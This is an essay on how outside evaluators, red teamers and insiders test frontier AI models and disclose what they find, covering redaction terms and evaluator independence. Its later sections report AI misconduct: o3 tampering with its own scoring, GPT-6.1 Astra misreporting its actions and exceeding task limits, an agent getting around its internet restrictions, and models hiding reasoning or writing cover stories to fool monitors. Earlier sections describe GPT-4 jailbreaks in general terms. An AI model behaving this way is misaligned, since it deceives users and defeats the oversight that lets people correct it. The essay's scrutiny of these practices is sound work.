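OpenAI's progress is harder to assess. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quoted the company as saying it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors" and would give details within weeks. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI was therefore letting outsiders examine sensitive systems and publish unfavorable findings, but a three-week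 test is much less than the lasting presence Amodei had promised at Anthropic.

Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to evaluators, even when the evaluators work in the company's offices. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News. Two employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

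### Two redactions in one paragraph

We can now see what a narrow clause would do. Suppose that Larkfield hosts an evaluator organisation called Tarnside, which includes the following paragraph in its draft report on Heron:

> Heron wrote usable laboratory instructions in 9 of 20 attempts with one role-play prompt. The prompt reads: [140 words of working text]. A tester reported the prompt to Larkfield on 10 February, and a manager scheduled the repair for after the launch on 3 March.

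Larkfield asks Tarnside to remove the text of the prompt. It also asks Tarnside to remove the last sentence, which it calls commercially sensitive. Their agreement lets Larkfield redact details that could help someone misuse a model, along with customer data and genuine trade secrets, but never a finding because it is unfavourable. Tarnside accepts the first request and refuses the second, and the published paragraph reads:

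> Heron wrote usable laboratory instructions in 9 of 20 attempts with one role-play prompt. [Larkfield removed the text of the prompt, which could help someone misuse the model. The removal does not affect our conclusions.] A tester reported the prompt to Larkfield on 10 February, and a manager scheduled the repair for after the launch on 3 March.

This paragraph gives an attacker nothing to copy, but a regulator can still see how often the safeguards failed and how Larkfield responded. Under a clause like the one in OpenAI's August agreement, Larkfield could have removed the whole paragraph. Under the terms of METR's pilot, it could have removed the last sentence, and readers would have learned of the removal only if Tarnside considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

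If Tarnside published its report on 20 February, before the repair, the last sentence would also be useful to attackers. Larkfield would then have a fair reason to delay that sentence, though not to delete it. The delay needs a fixed end, such as 30 days after launch, because otherwise Larkfield could keep its decision secret by never repairing the flaw.

The categories also need careful wording. Amodei's September proposal would let a developer redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Nearly every unfavourable finding is commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense, because customers may read it and leave. Unless the ban on removing unfavourable findings takes priority, a developer could redact most of them as commercially sensitive. Legal privilege could cause a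 similar problem if the manager had discussed the delay only in an email asking Larkfield's lawyers for advice. Larkfield might then claim that the email was privileged, and Tarnside would need another source for the date of the repair.

A clause can also be too narrow. A dangerous prompt doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories that CNA named for Anthropic's agreement, though these are examples and may not be the full list. If Larkfield's agreement had only those three, Larkfield would have no right to remove the prompt. Tarnside would have to leave it out voluntarily, as one would expect a responsible evaluator to do.

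### What government institutes hold back

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends "selective disclosure", which means withholding details if sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the evaluation. It otherwise advises evaluators to document their methods, specify which version of a system they tested, and report uncertainties and possible errors.

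The UK AI Security Institute, summarising the Canadian document, described it as a case for maximum transparency and gave examples of what evaluators should still withhold. These included sensitive details about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, datasets for testing cyberattack skills, and insights into jailbreaks. Some of this material is dangerous, and some stops being useful once it is public. Developers may train later models on published test questions, deliberately or not, and those models will then score well without being safer.

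Under this principle, Tarnside's published paragraph would look much the same, but the evaluator makes the decision itself and has no reason to protect Larkfield's reputation. The principle doesn't cover what happens if the developer objects to a finding, or how long the developer may delay a report. Britain's institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, get much of their early access through arrangements with developers, and we can't infer from a general commitment to transparency what either body has promised a particular company.

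The British institute's results can also reach the public through the company it assessed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, included a section on the institute's evaluation of how well overseers can monitor the model. Readers are most likely to look there, but the developer publishes the card and surrounds the findings with its own account of the model, so it is better if the institute can publish a separate report too.

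### Does the need for access soften findings?

An evaluator with strong publication rights may still hesitate to use them. If Tarnside publishes findings that embarrass Larkfield this year, Larkfield may choose another evaluator next year, and Tarnside's right to publish will be of little use. NPR described evaluators as facing a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

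The best evidence that this happens comes from METR. It wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this had affected both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

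Dropping a claim that one can't solidly defend is good practice, but METR's account suggests that it may have held claims that criticised a company to a higher standard than claims that flattered one. METR stands by its conclusions despite these pressures, and an organisation that wanted to deceive its readers would hardly have volunteered this account. Still, the Frontier Risk Report is probably more reliable about its central conclusion than about which company behaved worst.

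Money is part of the problem for some evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says that many are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It could still pay its staff if it lost any one developer's goodwill, but it couldn't have written the Frontier Risk Report without the developers' cooperation.

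Charitable funding has also drawn criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum have close ties to the industry through billionaires, their foundations, and people who move between companies and evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1, the Forum's detailed standard for independent evaluations, has an employment check that misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His main objection is that the standard can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

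He illustrates this with an invented evaluator who is assessing his former employer. During the evaluation, the company offers him a much better-paid job, and he worries that he will lose both the job and his next invitation if his report is lukewarm. Gaps like these are good reasons to tighten the rules, but they don't prove that any real evaluator changed a finding.

Some evaluators, however, have kept their access after reporting unfavourable findings. METR published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in March, and in May it said that it would probably have disagreed with one of the company's risk conclusions based on the original evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. OpenAI let METR and Redwood return after their August investigation. But these examples include only evaluators that companies kept inviting, and we might never hear from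 one that lost its access, especially if an NDA kept it from explaining why.

Some changes would reduce the pressure. An agreement can guarantee access for a fixed period, so the company can't withdraw it after one bad report. Several evaluators can work at the same company, which makes an unusually lenient one easier to notice. Charnock et al. also suggest rotating evaluators, having their colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings, and barring evaluators for a time from taking jobs with a developer they have assessed. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from an institution they supervised.

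Anthropic has compared its own arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful but leaves out the examiners' legal authority, which means a bank can't exclude them because it disliked their last report. An Illinois law that Charnock and colleagues cite is a small step toward this because it requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But a developer could presumably still replace an auditor whose report it disliked.

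### The developers' case for control

Developers reply that they can't let outsiders publish whatever they learn. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Confidentiality is harder to manage with embedded evaluators, who may overhear conversations or see work unrelated to their assessment. They may also pick up undocumented know-how, such as how a company's engineers approach a difficult problem.

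The evaluators' own security is also a fair concern. In August 2026, METR disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believed neither incident had exposed sensitive information, but a company would want to know about both before sharing its secrets.

These are good arguments for controlling what information evaluators take away. Evaluators can work on company laptops, take no copies home and let the company screen their notes for sensitive material. If they also have to wait before joining a competitor, they may be less of a risk to trade secrets than the company's own engineers, who may be free to join one immediately. Security and trade secrets also justify letting the company remove particular details from a report, but not suppress the report itself, since Tarnside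 could tell the public that Heron's safeguards had failed without revealing how to defeat them or how Larkfield had trained the model.

Developers have a stronger argument about legal risk, though they are less likely to raise it publicly. If an evaluator writes down that a company ignored a warning, a court may later order someone to hand over the document. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny may create evidence against itself, while a competitor that refuses avoids doing so. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would offer no assurance. However, the unfairness to companies that volunteer is an argument for requiring assessments of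 all developers.

Technology may remove some of the conflict between developers and evaluators over confidential information. Evaluators have secrets too, chiefly their test questions, and each side would prefer to run a test without showing the other what it has. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes several attempts to make this possible. In 2024 OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, demonstrated one method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The secure computation took just over a minute, but it used GPT-2, a small and very old model, instead of a frontier model, and five rows from a biology dataset instead of a confidential test of biological risks. The demonstration showed that the method could run, but not whether it would be practical at full scale.

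A more recent test involved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and suggested this would matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. Such a system could let an institute use classified questions without showing them to the company. It would also prevent the company from training its model on questions from an earlier test.

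But the collaborators published only their method, and no score for the model. The reason may have been innocent, since they were trying out a technique rather than assessing the model's safety. Private computation can protect Tarnside's questions and Larkfield's model during the test, but Tarnside would still need an agreement that let it publish the score.

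## What happened when external testers spoke out?

An individual tester who thinks a developer is ignoring a danger can complain to its staff, to their superiors or to outsiders, but the developer can end the tester's access at any point. Nathan Labenz, an American entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 before its release, tried all three between 2022 and 2023. Other testers have talked to reporters with no apparent trouble, and one group of artists let the public use an unreleased model.

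### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

Labenz co-founded Waymark, which uses AI to make video advertisements. In late August 2022, OpenAI gave Waymark, a customer, a preview of the model that became GPT-4. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz recalls that within hours he preferred it to a search engine. OpenAI's staff seemed less sure of what they had built. Labenz asked to join a safety review, and they invited him to the red team.

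Labenz spent two months testing the model, 80 hours a week, without pay. By his count the project had about 30 participants, only half of them active, and most had little skill at writing prompts. OpenAI gave them little guidance and did not say when it would launch the model. It also barred them from running benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Labenz admits that he "skirted" this rule by typing in benchmark questions one at a time.

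OpenAI had trained the early version to satisfy users but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named possible targets. He was more worried by a later version that OpenAI said would refuse all unsafe requests. It refused when he simply asked how to kill the most people possible, but it answered when he added a few words to make it look as if it had already agreed to help. OpenAI's staff told him they couldn't reproduce the problem, and he offered them screenshots.

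Labenz didn't think GPT-4 was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and he told OpenAI that he supported its release. He was worried about the next model, because OpenAI's models seemed to be improving much faster than its ability to control them. He asked whether the company had set any conditions for launch, and what it would do if it couldn't control a more powerful system. According to his fullest account, which he gave on his own podcast, the staff told him that they had a plan but couldn't describe it. When he warned them that he felt obliged to tell someone else, they neither encouraged him nor told him not to.

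Labenz first consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who had heard rumours of GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do. They advised him to stay within the chain of command and speak to a member of OpenAI's board, and they put him in touch with one. Labenz, a customer, had been using the model for two months, but the board member had only seen a demonstration. The board member thanked him and promised to investigate.

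Another red teamer then told OpenAI what Labenz was doing. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build others. The staff running the red team called Labenz to a video meeting and removed him from the project for talking to people outside the company. The board member later wrote that Labenz had been "guilty of indiscretions" and that the matter would now stay internal.

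Labenz doesn't say in his essay what he had signed, so it's unclear whether he broke a contract. His conversations with his friends clearly didn't have OpenAI's approval and would have breached the confidentiality terms it published in 2025. His conversation with the board member is harder to call a leak, since a board can't supervise a company well if testers may not talk to it. However, Labenz reached the board through the same friends he wasn't supposed to consult. OpenAI could have avoided this by giving its testers a senior person to contact.

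After his removal, Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress but decided to wait. Weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and safeguards that worked much better than those he had tested. He wrote to the company to say how pleased he was, but also warned that showing testers alarming behaviour while telling them nothing about its plans could radicalise some of them. He says OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

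### A year before the full story

Labenz began speaking publicly about his findings as soon as GPT-4 launched in March 2023. In The Cognitive Revolution's *GPT4*, recorded about a day after the launch, he described how readily the early model had helped with questions about mass killing and mentioned how little OpenAI had told its testers. Two weeks later he devoted an episode of his own podcast to the red team, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. He withheld some newly discovered weaknesses to give OpenAI time to fix them. He also told listeners that the programme had "wound down", without saying that OpenAI had removed him from it.

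Labenz told that part in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The public had been using GPT-4 for eight months by then. He said he had waited because he didn't want to publicise criminal uses of the model and worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website.

He also revealed that OpenAI had failed to fix a flaw he had reported during the red-teaming. He had told the model to trick someone into giving up sensitive information, and had made it obvious that this was a crime. The prompt worked on every version of GPT-4 for about a year, although he reported it again after each update. It no longer worked on the version OpenAI released that November, but a subtler prompt still worked. He did not disclose the exact wording of the subtler prompt.

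Labenz's account is hard to verify because he kept everyone else anonymous and the replies he attributes to OpenAI come from his memory. He acknowledged that he had recalled the board meeting so often that his memory of it might have changed. Some later evidence fits his picture of a poorly informed board, though it doesn't confirm what happened at his meeting. Techzine's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch through Twitter* reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said the board wasn't told about ChatGPT in advance.

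He also should not be credited with Altman's dismissal. He doubted that he had caused it, and 80,000 Hours noted that almost everyone involved denied that the dispute was about a specific safety disagreement.

By late 2023, Labenz had become much less critical of OpenAI. He thought he had seen only a small part of its work, at a very early stage, and that its overall effort was serious, though perhaps still not adequate. So OpenAI could fairly argue that his alarm in 2022 rested on incomplete information. But he had repeatedly asked the company for more information, and it had refused.

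### GPT-4's testers in the press

Other GPT-4 testers spoke openly after the launch, apparently without trouble. *'The risk surface is massive'* (Smith, 2023), published on 22 March, is an interview with Paul Röttger, who had tested the model's ability to produce harmful content. A week later, Aviv Ovadya discussed the need for better testing in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023).

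The most detailed of these reports, *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), appeared in the Financial Times in April. Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of the 50 experts OpenAI had hired, including Labenz. They typically spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, and most of those interviewed earned around $100 an hour.

Some of what they described was alarming. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, had used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. After he connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it found somewhere to make the compound. The article did not name the compound or the manufacturer. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI, was surprised by how detailed its cyberattack instructions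 were. But she and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer during testing.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could still show bias. It also told Murgia that it had tested plug-ins, which connect the model to outside services, before releasing them. Many of the testers thought OpenAI's safety assessment had been rigorous. They worried mainly about what would happen once millions of people used the model and connected it to other systems. Heather Frase, who had tested GPT-4's ability to assist with crimes, wanted a public record of incidents involving language models.

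The article doesn't say whether these testers had permission to talk, but there are signs that OpenAI at least tolerated the interviews. The testers gave their names and employers, OpenAI responded to their concerns, and CSET, where Frase worked, advertised her interview on its website. OpenAI had also published many of the red team's findings in its report on GPT-4. None of this proves that OpenAI approved the interviews, and it may have been more tolerant because so many of the testers praised its work.

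OpenAI had already used the testers' findings to retrain GPT-4 before launch. The interviews let readers hear about the remaining problems from people outside the company.

### Anonymous praise

Some later testers were more cautious, even when they had little bad to report. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, apparently published in autumn 2024, drew on interviews with four people who had tested OpenAI's models. Labenz spoke under his own name, as did Leonard Tang, whose company Haize Labs had tested GPT-4o for OpenAI. The other two asked for anonymity because of the NDA they had signed. OpenAI usually asked red teamers to sign agreements covering certain specifics of the vulnerabilities they found.

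One tester worked on five or six successive pre-release versions of GPT-4o over three months. Another described OpenAI's team as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". The process seemed hectic but not rushed, and most testers thought OpenAI had listened to them and fixed the problems they found.

It's hard to see how an attacker could use any of this, and GPT-4o was already public. OpenAI didn't respond to Sherwood News, so we don't know whether it would have objected. The anonymous testers may have been more careful than their contracts required, but a tester who has signed an NDA has good reason to be careful, since she faces the consequences if she misreads it. Their anonymity wasn't especially good for OpenAI either, because praise from an anonymous tester is less convincing than praise from a named expert whose qualifications readers can check.

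### The Sora protest

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists who had been testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, let anyone use it. Under the name "PR-Puppets", they set up a page on Hugging Face that passed the public's requests to OpenAI's system. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, points out that this was far less damaging than releasing the model's code and weights. OpenAI could close the connection, and did after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. Before then, users made clips of up to ten seconds and posted them online.

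The artists explained themselves in an open letter that included the line "ARTISTS ARE NOT YOUR UNPAID R&D", according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024). They accused OpenAI of getting hundreds of artists to find bugs and give feedback for little more than a chance to have their films shown. They also objected that OpenAI wanted to approve every video before they shared it. They believed OpenAI was using them to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They weren't opposed to AI art, and they recommended several open-source video generators. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) reported that more than 600 artists signed the letter, but that number doesn't show how many had access to Sora or helped to open it.

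OpenAI rejected the accusations, saying that participation was voluntary and that artists didn't have to give feedback or even use the tool. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company said it required only that they use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details during development. If that was accurate, it's hard to see how giving strangers access could have complied. OpenAI paused access for all early users, including those who had nothing to do with the protest. Its statement promised artists more grants and events, but no wages for testing.

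Although the group described its members partly as red teamers, it was protesting about pay and control and didn't report a safety finding. The complaint about control still matters for safety, because if a company can veto every output its testers want to show, the public may see a model's best work but not its failures. But the artists could have made that complaint without letting anyone use Sora. The page also revealed details that had little to do with their complaint. The developer Tibor Blaho examined its code and found signs of several versions of Sora, including a "turbo" variant, and of features that OpenAI hadn't shown publicly.

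Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Goldman that anyone who remembered OpenAI's original commitment to open research would celebrate the artists' action. That seems a better argument for OpenAI to publish its research than for testers to open up a tool whose safeguards were still in development. But a letter about unpaid testing might have received very little attention by itself.

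### Timing, channels and content

The cases differ most in what was already public when the testers spoke, and in what they chose to release.

| Disclosure | Timing | Earlier channels | Information released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labenz to friends and a board member, 2022 | Months before GPT-4's launch | OpenAI's red-team staff | GPT-4's abilities and weak safeguards, in private |
| Labenz's full public account, 2023 | Eight months after launch | OpenAI's staff, then a board member | How OpenAI handled his warnings, and a flaw it hadn't fully fixed |
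| GPT-4 testers' interviews, 2023 | From about a week to a month after launch | OpenAI's red-team staff | Test results, described in general terms |
| Sherwood News interviews | After the models' launch | OpenAI's red-team staff | Mostly the conditions of testing |
| Sora protest, 2024 | Before launch | Unclear | Use of the model, and complaints about the programme |

OpenAI tolerated named testers telling a newspaper that GPT-4 had suggested a chemical weapon, but it had expelled Labenz for private conversations that revealed much less. By the time the named testers spoke in April 2023, GPT-4 was no longer a secret, so OpenAI had less reason to be strict. But a warning is most useful before launch, when the company can still delay the release or fix the model, so a tester who waits until it's safe to speak may be too late to change anything.

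Using internal channels first didn't protect Labenz. He argued afterwards that governments should stop companies from cutting off red teamers who report concerns, and he hoped that organisations doing this work would negotiate protections of their own. Some have, including METR in its 2026 agreement with Anthropic. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let the US National Institute of Standards and Technology test their models before release, so a government body may now learn of a problem without a tester breaking confidentiality.

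Terms for individuals have improved less. Under the terms in the excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, a tester in Labenz's position might have clearer rules than he did, but would still need written approval to publish and could still lose access for consulting a friend without authorization.

The Sora artists released access to the model itself, which nobody could redact. Labenz could describe a flaw and leave out the wording that exploited it, and White could describe a chemical weapon without naming the compound, but people who had access to Sora could type in whatever they liked until OpenAI shut it down. Labenz's public account was more useful than another collection of shocking outputs would have been. OpenAI had already published plenty of shocking outputs, but it hadn't told anyone that a board member had never tried GPT-4, or that it had removed the tester who pointed this out.

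## What has been revealed about unreleased models from inside companies?

Employees can reveal how a company responded to a failed test, which external testers seldom learn. But outsiders have trouble checking these accounts because they can't try the model and many of the sources are anonymous.

Since 2022, people inside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have talked to the press about models the public couldn't use or about pre-launch tests. OpenAI has also voluntarily disclosed an unflattering result of its own, and a lawsuit forced Meta to disclose one.

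### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer whose work included testing LaMDA, a chatbot system, for hateful and discriminatory language. Google had announced LaMDA in 2021 but hadn't opened it to the public. Lemoine came to believe it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this, and they rejected it. He also looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA and took his complaints about Google to Congress. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. On 11 June the Washington Post reported his story, and he posted a long transcript of his conversations with LaMDA online.

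Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence didn't support them. Most outside experts agreed. Google dismissed him in July for violating its employment and data security policies.

The transcript let readers see how weak the evidence was. Lemoine and a colleague had assembled it from several sessions and edited some of their own questions, though they said they had not edited LaMDA's answers. Early on, Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. Language models tend to produce answers that agree with a question's premise, so LaMDA's agreement proved very little. If an anonymous source had only told a reporter that LaMDA described itself as sentient, readers could not have noticed the leading question.

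It's hard to find any change at Google that resulted from the disclosure. In August 2022 the company let some members of the public try a limited version of LaMDA, but it had announced that plan in May, before Lemoine went public.

### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing three anonymous people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had squeezed an important set of safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI had recently adopted a procedure for checking whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The sources said that staff felt pressure to finish in time for the launch in May, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

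OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests, whom the Post didn't name, confirmed that the tests had taken a week. This person thought that was enough time to complete them but said the team was rethinking its approach. The company and its critics therefore agreed on how long the tests took but disagreed about whether it was long enough.

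The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. More than 100 external red teamers worked on GPT-4o between early March and late June, according to the system card OpenAI published in August. A reader who heard only about the week would underestimate how much testing took place. The red teamers were doing a different job, though, and some of their work came after the launch, so their number alone could also mislead.

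Later in July, five US senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices and asked whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. The Post's story may have contributed to OpenAI's agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology the following month, but Anthropic, which the letter wasn't about, signed one too.

### Days to test o3

Similar complaints reached the press the next spring, this time before the launch. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, notes in *Anonymous Sources* that one of the eight was testing o3, a model OpenAI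 planned to launch the following week.

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before its launch. Testers said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a test that lasts a few days might miss such capabilities.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two more technical complaints from the sources. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous its models could become after fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow subject such as biology). The sources said it had done this only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions saved during a model's development, and then released a later version.

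OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also maintained that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models, that no common standard required fine-tuning, and that it documented its methods openly. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred the newsletter to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks.

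Readers could partly check the complaint about fine-tuning themselves. OpenAI's published safety report for an earlier model, o3-mini, included a biology result from a fine-tuned GPT-4o but no such result for newer models.

Better evidence came with o3 itself, when OpenAI disclosed in the model's system card that METR's evaluation had "spanned 15 days" and used earlier checkpoints. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR calling this "a relatively short time." METR had also tested o3 only with simple supporting software, and expected that more effort would get better performance from it.

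AIWI says METR corroborated the Financial Times, which is only partly true. METR's account confirms that one outside evaluator had about two weeks and worked on early versions, but not that anyone inside OpenAI had only a few days. According to the system card, outside assessors received the final launch candidates as well as the checkpoints, which weakens the complaint about testing the wrong version.

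METR found a serious problem with o3 within fifteen days. It asked o3 to make a piece of software run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts o3 tampered with the scoring instead, in some cases by altering the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly good result. METR still concluded that testing a model only after its training is complete lets outsiders give only limited assurances.

OpenAI still launched o3 the next week, as planned. AIWI credits the story with prompting scrutiny in Congress but doesn't identify a particular inquiry.

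### Meta's test results in court

The most precise figures came from a lawsuit, so no employee had to break a promise of confidentiality. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta for allegedly designing its products in ways that failed to protect children from predators. Meta gave him internal records during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, read them as an expert witness and described some of them in court on 16 February 2026.

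One record was a red-teaming report dated 6 June 2025. It gave failure rates for three categories of conversation, which Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reported from the courtroom video:

- 66.8% for child sexual exploitation
- 63.6% for sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate
- 54.8% for suicide and self-harm

A failure meant that the product had violated Meta's own content policies. Red teamers try to provoke failures, so these numbers don't measure how often ordinary chats with children became sexual, but they do show that the product's defences were poor. If each attempt had an independent 66.8% chance of success, someone who tried three times would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

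It was less clear what Meta had tested. The first version of the Axios story referred to "its chatbots" and mentioned that Meta had released AI Studio, a tool for creating personalised chatbots, to the broader public in July 2024, so a reader would naturally assume that the results came from a product children were already using. Meta hadn't yet responded to a request for comment. Axios later changed the headline to *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), presumably after hearing from the company. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice about McCoy's testimony, kept the original headline and its implication that the product was already in use.

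The correction matters a great deal because the report is evidence that Meta exposed children to a danger it had measured if they were using the product, but if Meta never released it, the red team may have done its job. The percentages can't show whether Meta held the product back because of them.

Other evidence in the case concerned products already on the market. Hughes (2026) reported in *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* that McCoy also told the court that internal documents showed Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing. According to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, documents made public the month before the trial showed that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.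 These allegations are more serious than a failed test of an unreleased product, and one shouldn't use the 66.8% figure to prove them.

It's also hard to trace any consequence to the red-teaming report alone, since Meta had paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January, before McCoy testified. Disclosure through lawsuits is slow, too. The public learned of the results more than eight months after Meta did.

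### OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of its results in internal safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained it on the record. The news was therefore not simply a leak. The New York Times also covered the cancellation, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

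OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived its users more than its predecessor did, sometimes by misreporting what it had done. It was also worse at staying within the limits of a task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the model would carry on without asking permission and use outside tools when this was unsafe.

Despite these faults, the new model was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for giving up before a task is finished. For example, an AI agent asked to repair a program may find that it needs a database it isn't allowed to open. A lazy agent would give up at once, while an overly persistent one would look for another way into the database. Jain said that getting this balance right was still difficult.

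An admission like this is fairly credible because it hurt OpenAI, which had to abandon a launch and explain itself the day before its annual developer conference. But the company also got to present the cancellation as proof of its high standards, and the reported findings didn't include any rates. A model described as more deceptive than its predecessor might deceive users in 2% of tasks instead of 1%, or in 40% instead of 20%, and outsiders would react very differently to those two results.

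Mint also treated findings about other models as support. The UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-6 Astra, the earlier version, was more likely than older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI had also disclosed that an agent got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, but said this agent wasn't running on GPT-6.1 Astra. These findings make the cancellation easier to understand, but they don't show how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved.

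OpenAI decided to cancel the launch before the press coverage, so the coverage didn't cause the decision. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that the company planned to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model, possibly for later versions of GPT-6.

### Two dozen sources on OpenAI and Anthropic

The broadest claims appeared in Axios on 24 November 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) wrote that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates".

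The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on the market. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans before it acts on them, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some researchers and staff feared that executives would put profits first.

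Neither company's published reply denied these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It added that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the story contained no response from executives to the specific accusation about profits.

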